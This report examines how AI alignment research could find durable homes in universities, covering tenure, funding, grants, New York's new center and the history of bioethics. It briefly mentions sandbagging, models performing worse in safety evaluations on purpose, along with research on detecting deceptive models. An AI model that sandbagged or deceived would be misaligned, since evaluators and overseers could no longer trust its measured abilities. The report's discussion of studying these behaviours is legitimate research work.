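# Building durable academic homes for AI alignment research outside frontier labs

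## What is an academic home for a research field?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and stay under human oversight. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also do much of the research on whether those models are safe. An academic home for alignment research would be an institution inside a university, or closely tied to universities, that could do this work for decades, independently of the labs and with enough computing power. Other fields, including bioethics and computer science, also sought academic homes when they were young, and they did not all end up with the same kind.

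The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report deliberately does not specify whose intentions these are. They may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Alignment research comes in several kinds, which need very different equipment.

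Some of it is theory, which means reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, a research center, does work of this sort, and a group like that can get a long way on salaries and a seminar room. Other researchers run experiments on behaviour. They put a model into a situation and record what it does, for instance whether it performs worse in a safety evaluation than it does elsewhere, a pattern that experimenters have seen and named sandbagging. For that they have to run the model many times. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model, looking for the parts responsible for a given behaviour among billions or trillions of internal parameters, the weights. They need the weights themselves, which the labs mostly keep private for their best models. (Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability methods still rest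 on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.)

The labs' share of this work depends on what one counts. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences says in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that leading labs do most of the safety research on the largest models. Paper counts are more mixed. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for such work than any of the universities. This category is broader than alignment because it includes bias and ethics, where the universities are stronger.

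A later count on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, suggests the labs account for a smaller share of safety research. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still missing. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, or roughly a tenth between them. But the count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, and the labs publish a good deal in those forms.

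The labs probably do not write most of the safety papers, but they do have the models. Industry now makes over 90 percent of notable AI models, and the most capable ones are also the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Labs hold internal systems stronger than anything they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so almost no one else can afford to replicate one. An outsider who discovers something about a public model often cannot check whether it also holds for the lab's stronger internal one.

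There are reasons to want people outside the AI companies to check the evidence about their models. One expert in the interview study *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) remarked that much of this evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complain that Google DeepMind now holds back papers for six months and reviews them more strictly before release. The labs also hire the people who might do the checking. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Chandar and Frazier describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for the labs. But another interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* suspected AI safety researchers of some prejudice against universities, because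 they think a lot of the good work has come from elsewhere.

### How a university employs researchers

A university is more like a federation of departments than a company. Each department hires and tenures its own professors and grants degrees. To hire a professor, it normally needs a dean, who oversees a group of departments, to approve the salary. The department's professors then interview candidates and vote, and the dean and the provost (the chief academic officer) approve or reject their choice. Most of the people who judge a newcomer's work have therefore made their careers on something else, which is a much larger problem for a subject that is ten or twenty years old than for physics.

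After a probationary period, usually about six years in the United States, a university either grants a professor tenure, which is a permanent post, or lets them go. Under the grounds in *Tenure Perspectives and Challenges* (2002), from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a university may end a tenured post for cause (such as incompetence or misconduct), because it is closing a program, or in a financial emergency of the whole institution. In 2010, the University of Nevada, Reno, closed 23 degree programs and released nearly twenty tenured professors, according to the AAUP. Publishing a paper that annoys a donor or a company is not among the grounds, and that protection is most of the reason tenure matters for research on powerful companies.

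Hard money is salary that the institution guarantees, typically from tuition, state funds or its own capital. Soft money is salary that somebody has to raise in grants, and when the grant ends, the job usually ends too. Universities also add overhead to a grant's research costs, a percentage that pays for buildings, electricity and administrators. At a rate of 50 percent, $200,000 of research costs the funder $300,000. Many foundations refuse to pay the full rate, and the university then has to cover the difference, which may make a dean less enthusiastic about the grant.

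A gift belongs to the university, even if a professor spent years courting the donor, so the money stays when the professor leaves. The university must follow any restrictions the donor places on its use. Grants also formally go to the university, but a departing professor can often take the unspent money along if the funder and the university agree. An endowment is a gift that the university invests, spending only a few percent of it each year (the payout). At a payout of 4 percent, $10 million provides $400,000 a year, in principle forever.

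### Five models

The most ambitious model is a department of alignment research. It could hire professors, judge them by its own standards and train doctoral students. But it would need a lot of hard money and the consent of a university whose other departments want the same posts. It would also need undergraduates, because departments generally justify their budgets by teaching.

A university center is much easier to start. It is a research unit that usually cannot tenure professors and relies largely on grants and gifts. The Regents of the University of California's *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) lets the university's president create or close a research unit after taking advice from the campuses and the faculty senate, and requires periodic review for any unit to continue. Under the same policy, these units have no budget for faculty positions and "shall confer no professorial titles," so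 their professors hold those titles through departments. At UC Davis, under *APM UCD Appendix II-C* (1991), the chancellor appointed a center director's deputy on the recommendation of the director, a dean and a vice chancellor. Other universities have looser rules, but their centers commonly depend on departments too.

A joint appointment uses the powers of existing departments to give a researcher a professorship, so nobody has to found a new one. Two units, such as computer science and philosophy, share the post and split the salary, the teaching and the decision on tenure. The risks are that each unit treats the alignment work as the other's responsibility, and that the candidate has to satisfy two sets of colleagues.

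In a research network, a shared institute coordinates people who stay employed at their own universities. The Stanford directors want something like this on a large scale, with university centers on several continents sharing computation, models and staff. In November 2026, New York State launched a statewide center at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 scientists, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Networks have many of the same limits as centers. Under the University of California's *V. Research Units*, a unit that spans several campuses has a first term of five years. A successful one typically lasts fifteen years and can be extended after a good review. Such a unit cannot appoint faculty or offer formal courses.

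A freestanding institute is a non-profit research body outside any university, often with university affiliates. It can choose its own hires and set their salaries without a faculty vote. However, it can't offer tenure or degrees, and it has no larger institution to support it through a bad year. In bioethics, the Hastings Center is a well-known example of this model, and Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics is a well-known example of a university center. Universities already do alignment research under several of the five models, and institutions often mix them.

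### When a field has settled in

A field is institutionalized when it can replace its people without anyone having to argue again for its existence, which takes more than a single good center. The visible signs are degrees, journals, a supply of students, regular funding, and posts that universities advertise in the field's name. Regular funding can come from an annual grant program or from a set-aside, a fixed share of a larger research budget that a rule reserves for one purpose.

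In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) tried to explain how a group of researchers gets that far. They argue that the process works much like a political movement. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. Resistance is part of the definition because without it the work is ordinary research, and nobody needs to organize. The movement is political, even if its members wouldn't call it that, because they want posts, money and attention that other people currently have.

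They offer four propositions, all qualified by "other things being equal". A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their discipline (they can take the risk, which most doctoral students cannot). It is more likely to succeed when it has access to jobs, research money, prestige, and rare equipment or data. It also does better when it has more access to places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Finally, its members have to present their ideas in a way that connects with what people in the field already care about.

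According to the theory, as summarized in *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, a movement can succeed only if its members eventually hold secure academic posts, and the department is a key unit for passing on its identity and culture. Recruitment also depends on access to departments and laboratories, especially those with graduate programs. On this view, a field made up only of centers and institutes would be in a weak position, however good its research. The note-taker doubts in passing that departments are still so important, which seems reasonable for a field where so many of the jobs are in companies.

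The propositions are closer to a checklist than a forecast, because Frickel and Gross drew on a varied set of successes and failures and did not survey movements systematically. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said he would most like to see comparative studies, since single cases reveal little about broader institutional forces. He was firmer in rejecting the belief that the best new ideas drive science, which he thinks is largely mistaken because ideas also need champions who build networks and alliances. This fits the conference figures, where accepted papers grew a hundredfold in seven years, but that growth cannot by itself create permanent posts.

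Under the theory, a successful movement need not be independent. A field could have professors, journals and many students and still study only what its sponsors allow, using the models they choose to share.

### Three tests

Independence is the freedom to choose questions, obtain evidence and publish results without a funder's or host's consent. The practical test is who can veto a topic or a paper. Contracts determine much of this, including whether a company can block a draft or only comment on it, who picks the projects that get money, and whether a lab can withdraw access to a model after a paper it dislikes. Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give tightly constrained access and require corporate approval before publication. A group under those terms fails the test even if the company never refuses anything, because researchers who expect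 a refusal will tend to pick other topics. Universities can also veto research, though usually less openly, such as by leaving a post empty.

An academic home's compute access can be judged by what its researchers can run and who sets the terms. Compute is the processing power needed to train and study AI models, most of it from specialised chips called GPUs. The non-profit Center for AI Safety lends outside researchers time on a cluster of 80 A100 GPUs, free of charge but by application (Center for AI Safety, *Compute Cluster*). In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British AI safety research $250 million in computing power (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). That is far more, but it runs for five years, about the length of one doctorate, and comes from a company that sells chips to the labs.

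The amount a group needs also keeps rising. Development costs for the leading models have grown by an estimated 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, a budget equal to 1 percent of the cost of a leading model today would cover less than 0.1 percent of the cost of one two years from now. Researchers also need access to models, which can range from sending queries to inspecting and changing the weights. Buying more GPUs won't give them the weights of a model that a lab keeps private.

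Longevity is the ability to survive the loss of a founder, a main funder or a host's support. The best evidence of it is having already survived one of these losses. For a young institution, the indicators are how many salaries are hard money, whether anyone besides the founder holds a permanent post, and how much of the budget comes from the largest donor. The whole field looks vulnerable to losing its largest donor. Among the safety papers in the LessWrong count, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the next philanthropic funder has 10. Carnegie Mellon's conceptual center thanks only one funder, Coefficient Giving, on its home page.

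Survival can be a misleading measure of durability. A center under pressure can keep its name and director but move to whatever topic currently has funding. After ten years it may do no alignment research at all, which for the purposes of this report counts as closing.

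## Where do universities do alignment research now?

In late 2026, much of the alignment research at universities comes from professors with posts in other subjects, such as computer science, statistics or economics. They pay for it with grants that usually last one to three years. There are also several research centers, a new statewide network in New York, and some departments of "AI and Society" that might hire an alignment researcher but don't have to.

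### Departments and centers

The State University of New York (SUNY), a public system of 64 campuses, has come fairly close to the department model. In May 2024, it announced new departments of AI and Society at some of its campuses (SUNY, 2024). At the University at Buffalo, the state has committed money to the department and the provost's office will provide recurring funds, according to FuzeHub's *SUNY Symposium Amplifies UB’s Role in AI Study, Development*. Because the provost's funding is recurring, the department could probably outlast any single grant or donor.

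"AI and Society" is a much wider subject than alignment, though. The School of Computing at Binghamton University, another SUNY campus, advertised a post in AI and Society starting in September 2026 (*Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor*). AI safety came first among the suggested areas, but the safety topics included bot detection, coordinated fake accounts and the integrity of online platforms, as well as building trustworthy AI systems. Someone could earn tenure there for work on bot networks without ever studying whether a model does what its developers intend.

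Carnegie Mellon's center, Conceptual Research on Safe AI, studies a subject close to alignment but lists only one funder. The University of California San Diego opened its Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence in October 2026, but research units in the University of California system cannot grant professorial titles. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which began with a private gift in 2019, has a wider remit that includes law and public policy. Centers like these can run seminars, pay postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, and bring together colleagues who would otherwise never meet.

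### The New York center

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is probably the biggest of the new ventures, and its design changed a good deal in its first ten months. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it on January 21, 2026, as a center at Binghamton University. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), Binghamton would immediately start a national search for the center's leaders and affiliated faculty. An early description, Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, lists recruiting professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to Binghamton itself as one of the center's main aims.

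The center Hochul launched on November 10 looks more like a research network. Its 80-odd scientists will stay at their home institutions around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Neither interim co-director comes from Binghamton or SUNY. Greg Morrisett is the dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. The state still plans to recruit nationally, so Binghamton may yet gain new professors.

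Several reasons could explain the change, though the state may not have acted on any of them. A network can start with people who already have jobs, while hiring new professors takes many months and requires a department's vote. Binghamton also started with few alignment researchers. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* lists five examples of AI research on campus. Four are about detecting AI-generated content, studying cyberbullying and hate speech, reducing clickbait, and building robots. Only one, on making large models more secure and reliable, is close to the center's main subject.

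The center's research plans are also broad. Understanding how models work and aligning them with intended goals together make up one area. Others include the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification), the behavior of systems that act on their own, hardware security, and the use of AI in science and biosecurity. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) gives a shorter summary from the governor's office with four aims, including ensuring that systems behave as intended and using AI to advance scientific discovery. With this range, the center could move most of its work into medicine or materials without changing its mission statement.

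The center's funding comes in two parts with different purposes. One is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. Binghamton University describes the gift as operating money for the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research activities, so it apparently intends to spend the money rather than invest it as an endowment. Spent evenly over ten years, the gift would provide $3 million a year, or about $37,500 for each of 80 scientists, which is less than a doctoral student usually costs a grant. As an endowment with a 4 percent payout, it would produce $1.2 million a year, enough for a handful of professors and their assistants. Either way, most of the 80 will need other money for most of their work.

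The remaining $25 million is capital, meaning money for a building and equipment. SUNY presented it in January as an investment that came with the gift. Binghamton University was more cautious and called it "proposed", with the center in temporary premises while the university lobbied for a permanent building. By November it was one part of a package that also included operating and capital support from the state. For longevity, the operating support could matter more than the building if the legislature renews it each year, because it could pay salaries after the gift has gone. (The capital also came with a condition: Binghamton agreed to a rebranding that brings it closer to the SUNY name and logo.)

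The center starts in a fairly good position to be independent. Its announced money comes from the state and private donors, and Hochul argued for it by saying that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." But it relies heavily on Secunda, who led the donors and chairs the board of Empire AI, the shared computing project whose machines the center will use. It is also close to the state government. At the state's request, it will work with a new state office that will register large AI developers under a law taking effect in January 2027. That law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and requires the developers it covers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. If the state needs help interpreting those reports, it has a reason to keep funding the center, but a future governor with different views on AI regulation might not want the center's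 findings.

SUNY also calls it the first independent AI research center at any U.S. public university. The claim depends on a narrow definition of "independent," because Berkeley, also a public university, has housed the Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016.

### Professors with posts in other subjects

The lists of grant winners are the best guide to who does the rest of the work. John Duchi at Stanford has what this report calls a joint appointment, in statistics and electrical engineering. According to Stanford's department of management science and engineering, he leads a project on what data would make AI agents reflect people's honest preferences. Two of that department's professors, Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, work on it with him. Van Roy also has his own project, a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. Because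 Duchi's two departments are both established, he has the security of a professorship without either having to recognize alignment as an academic subject.

Several other winners are further from computer science. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who hold named chairs in economics, want to apply mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behavior, to the control of AI systems. For example, they are studying what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The solutions their optimiser reaches follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this helps them steer training away from misaligned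 ones.

In Canada, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta works on failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, a test of ten thousand will almost certainly miss it, and two models with very different failure rates will look equally safe. She plans to estimate how likely such failures are in language models, using existing statistical methods for rare events. Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will train models on simulated data from particle physics. Because he knows exactly what process generated the data, he can check whether a model has learned that process or only a pattern that resembles it.

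A lab would probably fund a different mix of research. Much of the university work is theory or statistics, which professors can do without owning a frontier model, and it brings in people who would never have applied to an alignment department. The mix also makes the field hard to see from outside, since a student looking for a place to study alignment would have to know, for example, that one of the relevant people at Yale is an economist.

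The pattern goes back at least to April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million that month for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. The recipients included researchers at Princeton, Northeastern, Concordia University in Montreal and the Technion in Israel. Another recipient, Surya Ganguli, won a grant from a different funder four years later. He held the same post at Stanford throughout, and neither funder had to pay to create it.

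Freestanding institutes compete for the same money. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won one of the 2026 grants for a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero is training the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce its incentive to deceive.

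### The grants that pay for it

Most of these 2026 projects receive money from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The fund started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is roughly £450,000 per project. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 of them, and gave grants to about one applicant in thirteen.

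In February the UK AI Security Institute said it would open a second round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on the fund's page that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A professor who spent the spring improving a proposal that narrowly missed the first round would have had no obvious place to send it.

The grant terms suit existing groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its answers to applicants, recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where the Institute pays directly. The fund pays monthly in arrears after reports on milestones, which is easier for a large university that can cover wages for a few months than for a small institute. It will pay fixed-term salaries, including those of doctoral students, but is not meant to fund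 a full four-year doctorate. It mostly excludes equipment for long-term use, and also training, because teams should already have the skills they need. These rules are reasonable for a fund that wants results within two years, but they rule out most of what a university would have to buy to build a new group.

Several partners in the fund also run programs of their own. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports researchers at universities across Canada, paid for four alignment projects, including Jiang's and Kahn's (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These projects brought the total in CIFAR's research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to sixteen. Three of the four winners hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so the new money went largely to people CIFAR already supported.

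Schmidt Sciences offers some of the largest grants. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI had two tiers, with decisions due in the summer. It also ran a smaller pilot on detecting deceptive behavior in models and steering them toward truthfulness. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) advertised the pilot to the university's researchers.

| Program | Size of a grant | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
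| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months recommended, or 4 to 6 if the Institute pays directly | UK AI Security Institute |
| CIFAR's alignment projects | $165,000 a year (presumably Canadian) | 1 year, with a possible second | Brooks |
| Schmidt Sciences, main call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million | 1 to 3 years | Schmidt Sciences |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Tel Aviv University |

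The largest grants in the table are roughly 75 times the smallest, but none lasts longer than three years. Schmidt Sciences argues that the field needs "sustained support" for ambitious research, because large projects take compute, people from several disciplines, and time. It also believes that commercial incentives for basic safety science are weak, especially where the benefits are spread widely or arrive late. If this is right, the research that most needs philanthropy is also the least suited to three-year grants. A funder could support a group for a long time by repeatedly renewing its grant, but the group can't promise anyone a job that depends on a renewal it hasn't yet received.

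Smaller programs fund work adjacent to alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for projects on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, and Systemic Safety Grants, which went to 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier labs, selected its latest grantees from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Illinois and Morgan State University, which will study AI in cybersecurity, and the University of Toronto, which will study how sanctions could regulate groups of AI systems. A total for "AI safety funding" at universities would probably include all of these grants, and would therefore be well above what alignment receives.

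### People and permanent posts

The number of people working on alignment at universities is hard to estimate. New York's figure of more than 80 counts scientists who already have jobs elsewhere, so adding it to their own universities' totals would count them twice. The Alignment Project's figure of 466 institutions counts places where someone wrote a proposal, and some may not be universities because the fund was also open to non-profits and companies. Counts of papers, such as the one on LessWrong, measure output, and one doctoral student can appear on several papers. Counting permanent posts would require checking staff lists person by person and deciding whether to include, for example, an economist with a single alignment grant.

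Even that count could mislead, because the posts belong to other subjects. Bergemann can work on alignment for as long as he holds his chair at Yale, but when he retires, the university will have no particular reason to look for another economist who does. The same is true of Duchi's post in statistics and electrical engineering. Frickel and Gross's theory makes secure academic posts a condition of success, and alignment has recruited people who hold such posts but has not secured many of its own. Buffalo's recurring funds are an exception, but the department that receives them could fill every position with people who study something else.

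This arrangement has advantages. A tenured statistician can publish a result that embarrasses a lab, lose the next grant and still have a salary. Universities got these researchers without having to vote on whether alignment deserves a department, and funders paid only for projects. Hiring the same range of people into new posts would have taken years, and some of them would not have moved.

Younger researchers carry most of the risk. If a project began soon after the February 2026 announcement and runs for the full recommended two years, its money will end in early 2028. A student who started a four-year doctorate on it will be about halfway through and need other funding. A postdoctoral researcher on the same grant will need another job, and could find one at a lab. The professor will still have a job, but may by then have a grant for something else.

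## How did bioethics get into universities and hospitals?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when a doctor may turn off a ventilator or what researchers must tell a patient before an experiment. In the late 1960s, the field had no institutes, journal or name. By the start of this century, most American medical schools had a bioethics center, institute or program, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bioethics Centers*. Like alignment, bioethics drew people from several disciplines to study the conduct of a powerful group that already employed most of the technical experts.

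*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, covers bioethics partly because it seemed similar to the young field of research on AI risk. Muehlhauser relied on a few published histories and warns that his summary might be substantially wrong. In his account, doctors were for decades the presumed authorities on medical ethics, which for them mostly meant doing a competent job for the patient. Dialysis, ventilators and heart transplants then raised questions that competence couldn't settle, such as who should get the only dialysis machine. Most doctors didn't want to spend their time on such questions, but some theologians and philosophers did.

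### Two institutes

Daniel Callahan had a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard but little wish to work at a university. In an essay for The Hastings Center's fiftieth anniversary, he recalled complaining that philosophers had stopped asking how to live, and a professor replying, "We don't do that kind of thing now." He became a magazine editor instead. Work on a book about abortion then led him into law, medicine and social science, and he concluded that such work needed an organization that no single discipline controlled. In 1969 he and a neighbor, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, founded the Hastings Center on the second floor of Callahan's house near New York.

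The center's early money came from two private donors, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard, as well as the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The foundations Callahan visited had no program for bioethics, so he learned not to mention ethics. In *An Interview with Dr. Daniel Callahan, Bioethics Pioneer*, he describes asking middle-aged foundation officers whether they had trouble caring for elderly parents or had adult children who couldn't have babies, then telling them the center worked on problems like these. Four or five times, someone found him money outside the regular program.

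Staying outside a university also let Callahan run the center his own way. It held small meetings, often in people's homes, and invited spouses and children. The night before one meeting between psychiatrists and brain researchers who disliked each other, the organizers set out to get everyone drunk, and Callahan says it worked. Although the center couldn't appoint professors, a connection with it could help philosophers get hired. One former associate, commenting on Callahan's essay for The Hastings Center, remembers that in 1984 such a connection was enough to bring philosophers job offers from medical schools.

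Andre Hellegers, an obstetrician on the Georgetown University faculty, thought that reproductive ethics needed sustained scholarship, which occasional conferences weren't providing. He proposed the Kennedy Institute of Ethics to the university's president, and it opened in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation. The institute was integrated into the university, with faculty chairs and a degree program run with the philosophy department. Muehlhauser reports that within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The Hastings Center had visiting scholars and a journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon led the field, but it offered no degree.

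According to a progress letter from the Kennedy Foundation (1972), five ethicists were at work six months after the first grant was announced, four paid by the foundation and one by Georgetown. The grant also had to pay for a building. Sargent Shriver, who signed the letter, was seeking another $25,000 a year for each of four more scholars. At that rate, the entire $1.35 million grant, invested with a 4 percent annual payout, would have supported about two scholars permanently. Shriver wondered whether it was premature to call bioethics a field.

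Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders of bioethics spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Foundation paid for programs at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and were lucky that so much came of them. He guesses that the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, though he found it hard to be sure.

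Both institutes have lasted more than fifty years, in quite different ways. At Georgetown, named chairs have helped a lot. The Rose F. Kennedy Chair has had four holders since 1973, and the university filled it again after the third retired in the summer of 2025, according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *M. Therese Lysaught appointed Rose F. Kennedy Chair in Christian Ethics*. The chair is still in Christian ethics, and Lysaught, the new holder, is also a professor of theology. A named chair can therefore preserve a donor's choice of subject for half a century, which is a good reason to choose the name carefully. The institute's director holds a professorship named after Hellegers and has joint appointments in medicine and philosophy, according to its staff page. Some of the institute's students also return. Christine Grady, a nurse who chose Georgetown for her doctorate partly because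 the institute was there, came back in 2026, according to the institute.

Hastings has to raise most of its money anew each year. Draft accounts in The Hastings Center's *Charting a Course* (2025) show revenue of $4.5 million for 2024, a little over a quarter of it from government grants, and an operating loss of $120,000. Its investments were worth $10.8 million, and a 4 percent payout from them would cover less than a tenth of its expenses. Philanthropy provides 45 percent of revenue, according to the center's *Support Us*. Although these finances look fragile, the center has had six presidents and has outlived the founder who ran it for 27 years. A freestanding institute can evidently survive for a long time without an endowment that covers its costs. It helps that neither institute needed much equipment beyond a library, whereas an alignment institute of the same size would also have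 to pay for compute.

### Commissions, hospitals and required courses

Two institutes and a few dozen scholars could still have faded away when the foundations lost interest, but the government gave them something to do. In 1972, when both institutes were already open, the press revealed that the U.S. Public Health Service had for decades left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study the disease. The scandal created demand for the institutes' work. In 1974, Congress set up a national commission to work out principles for research on human beings. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who had joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, was the main author of the commission's Belmont Report.

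Hospitals came next. In 1976, New Jersey's highest court ruled that the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman who had permanently lost consciousness, could have her ventilator removed, and it gave hospital ethics committees a part in such decisions. According to figures Muehlhauser quotes from the historian Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013), a survey published in 1983 found that only 4.3 percent of more than 400 larger hospitals had an ethics committee, and by 1985 the share was 60 percent. The jump is so large that the two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital, but a presidential commission had by then urged hospitals to form committees and published a model law. In 1988 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, began to require a committee or something equivalent.

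Most hospitals may therefore have had an ethics committee before the accreditation rule existed. The rule probably still helped by getting the remaining hospitals to form committees and by stopping the others from dropping theirs once the subject became less fashionable.

But a hospital can meet a requirement to have an ethics committee without paying anyone to be an ethicist. A rule that AI developers must have a safety committee could easily be met without creating any paid jobs, too.

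Teaching changed even more completely. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey, out of 102, required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen taught nothing on it, and 56 touched on it in courses on related subjects. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics during the first two years. Here too, the formal standard came after most schools had acted, when the Association of American Medical Colleges made ethics a learning goal for all accredited schools in 1998. Ten years later, a survey found required ethics coursework at all 59 schools in its sample.

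The bioethicists had a textbook ready when the courses began. Publishers had seen no market for textbooks on the subject because no school had required it, so instructors taught from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Beauchamp and James Childress. Generations of medical students learned from it to reason about autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. So did members of the new hospital committees, who had been told to consider ethics but had little else to guide them. Doctors who disliked the bioethicists' approach had no competing textbook to offer.

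A required course probably did more to create permanent posts than the hospital rule did, because someone has to teach it every year, whether or not a grant comes in. The closest equivalent for alignment would be a required course in computer science degrees. The new AI laws mostly create a different kind of demand. A company can comply with New York's law, for example, with its own staff.

### Did doctors leave the job open?

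Baker thinks this happened because American doctors had abandoned medical ethics. From 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) left doctors to interpret its ethical principles according to their own consciences. The profession therefore had no authoritative view to offer when legislators and judges wanted one on dialysis or dying patients. Legislators and judges turned instead to what Baker calls an "oddball collection" of intellectuals, including former theologians, philosophers, lawyers and a few nurses and doctors. The AMA even opposed hospital ethics committees, so it had little influence over them when they spread.

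Muehlhauser finds this account compelling. It also explains how a group with so little money could do so well. Bioethicists met the resistance that Frickel and Gross expect any new movement to face, because many doctors believed that medical ethics required medical expertise and perhaps nothing else. But the medical profession had declined the job for seventy years, so by the time doctors objected, they were trying to win it back.

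Baker points out that Europe had the same disruptive technologies, so technology alone can't explain why bioethics began in the United States. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service avoided the public argument that Americans had over dialysis by quietly giving it to younger patients and denying it to the elderly.

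Doctors' refusal to discuss ethics may speed up the creation of bioethics centers without being necessary for it. British doctors had not spent seventy years refusing to discuss ethics, and Britain still got bioethics centers, though later than the United States did. A government that wants advice from outside the profession might be enough. In 1982, the British government appointed a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to chair its committee on test-tube babies and embryo research, and by the 2000s a national research council was funding several university centers on the social effects of genomics. The two countries also differed in other ways that could matter, such as the role of private foundations and the courts, and a comparison of two or three countries can't separate these causes.

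If Baker is right, alignment has a harder start than bioethics had. Frontier labs still hire alignment researchers, publish their work and have opinions on what the rules should be, which makes them more like British doctors than American ones. A government could simply negotiate with them. Universities are more likely to find an opening in distrust of the labs' evidence, which is the reason Governor Hochul gave for New York's new center, than in a shortage of people at the labs who want to talk about safety.

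### A fixed share of the genome budget

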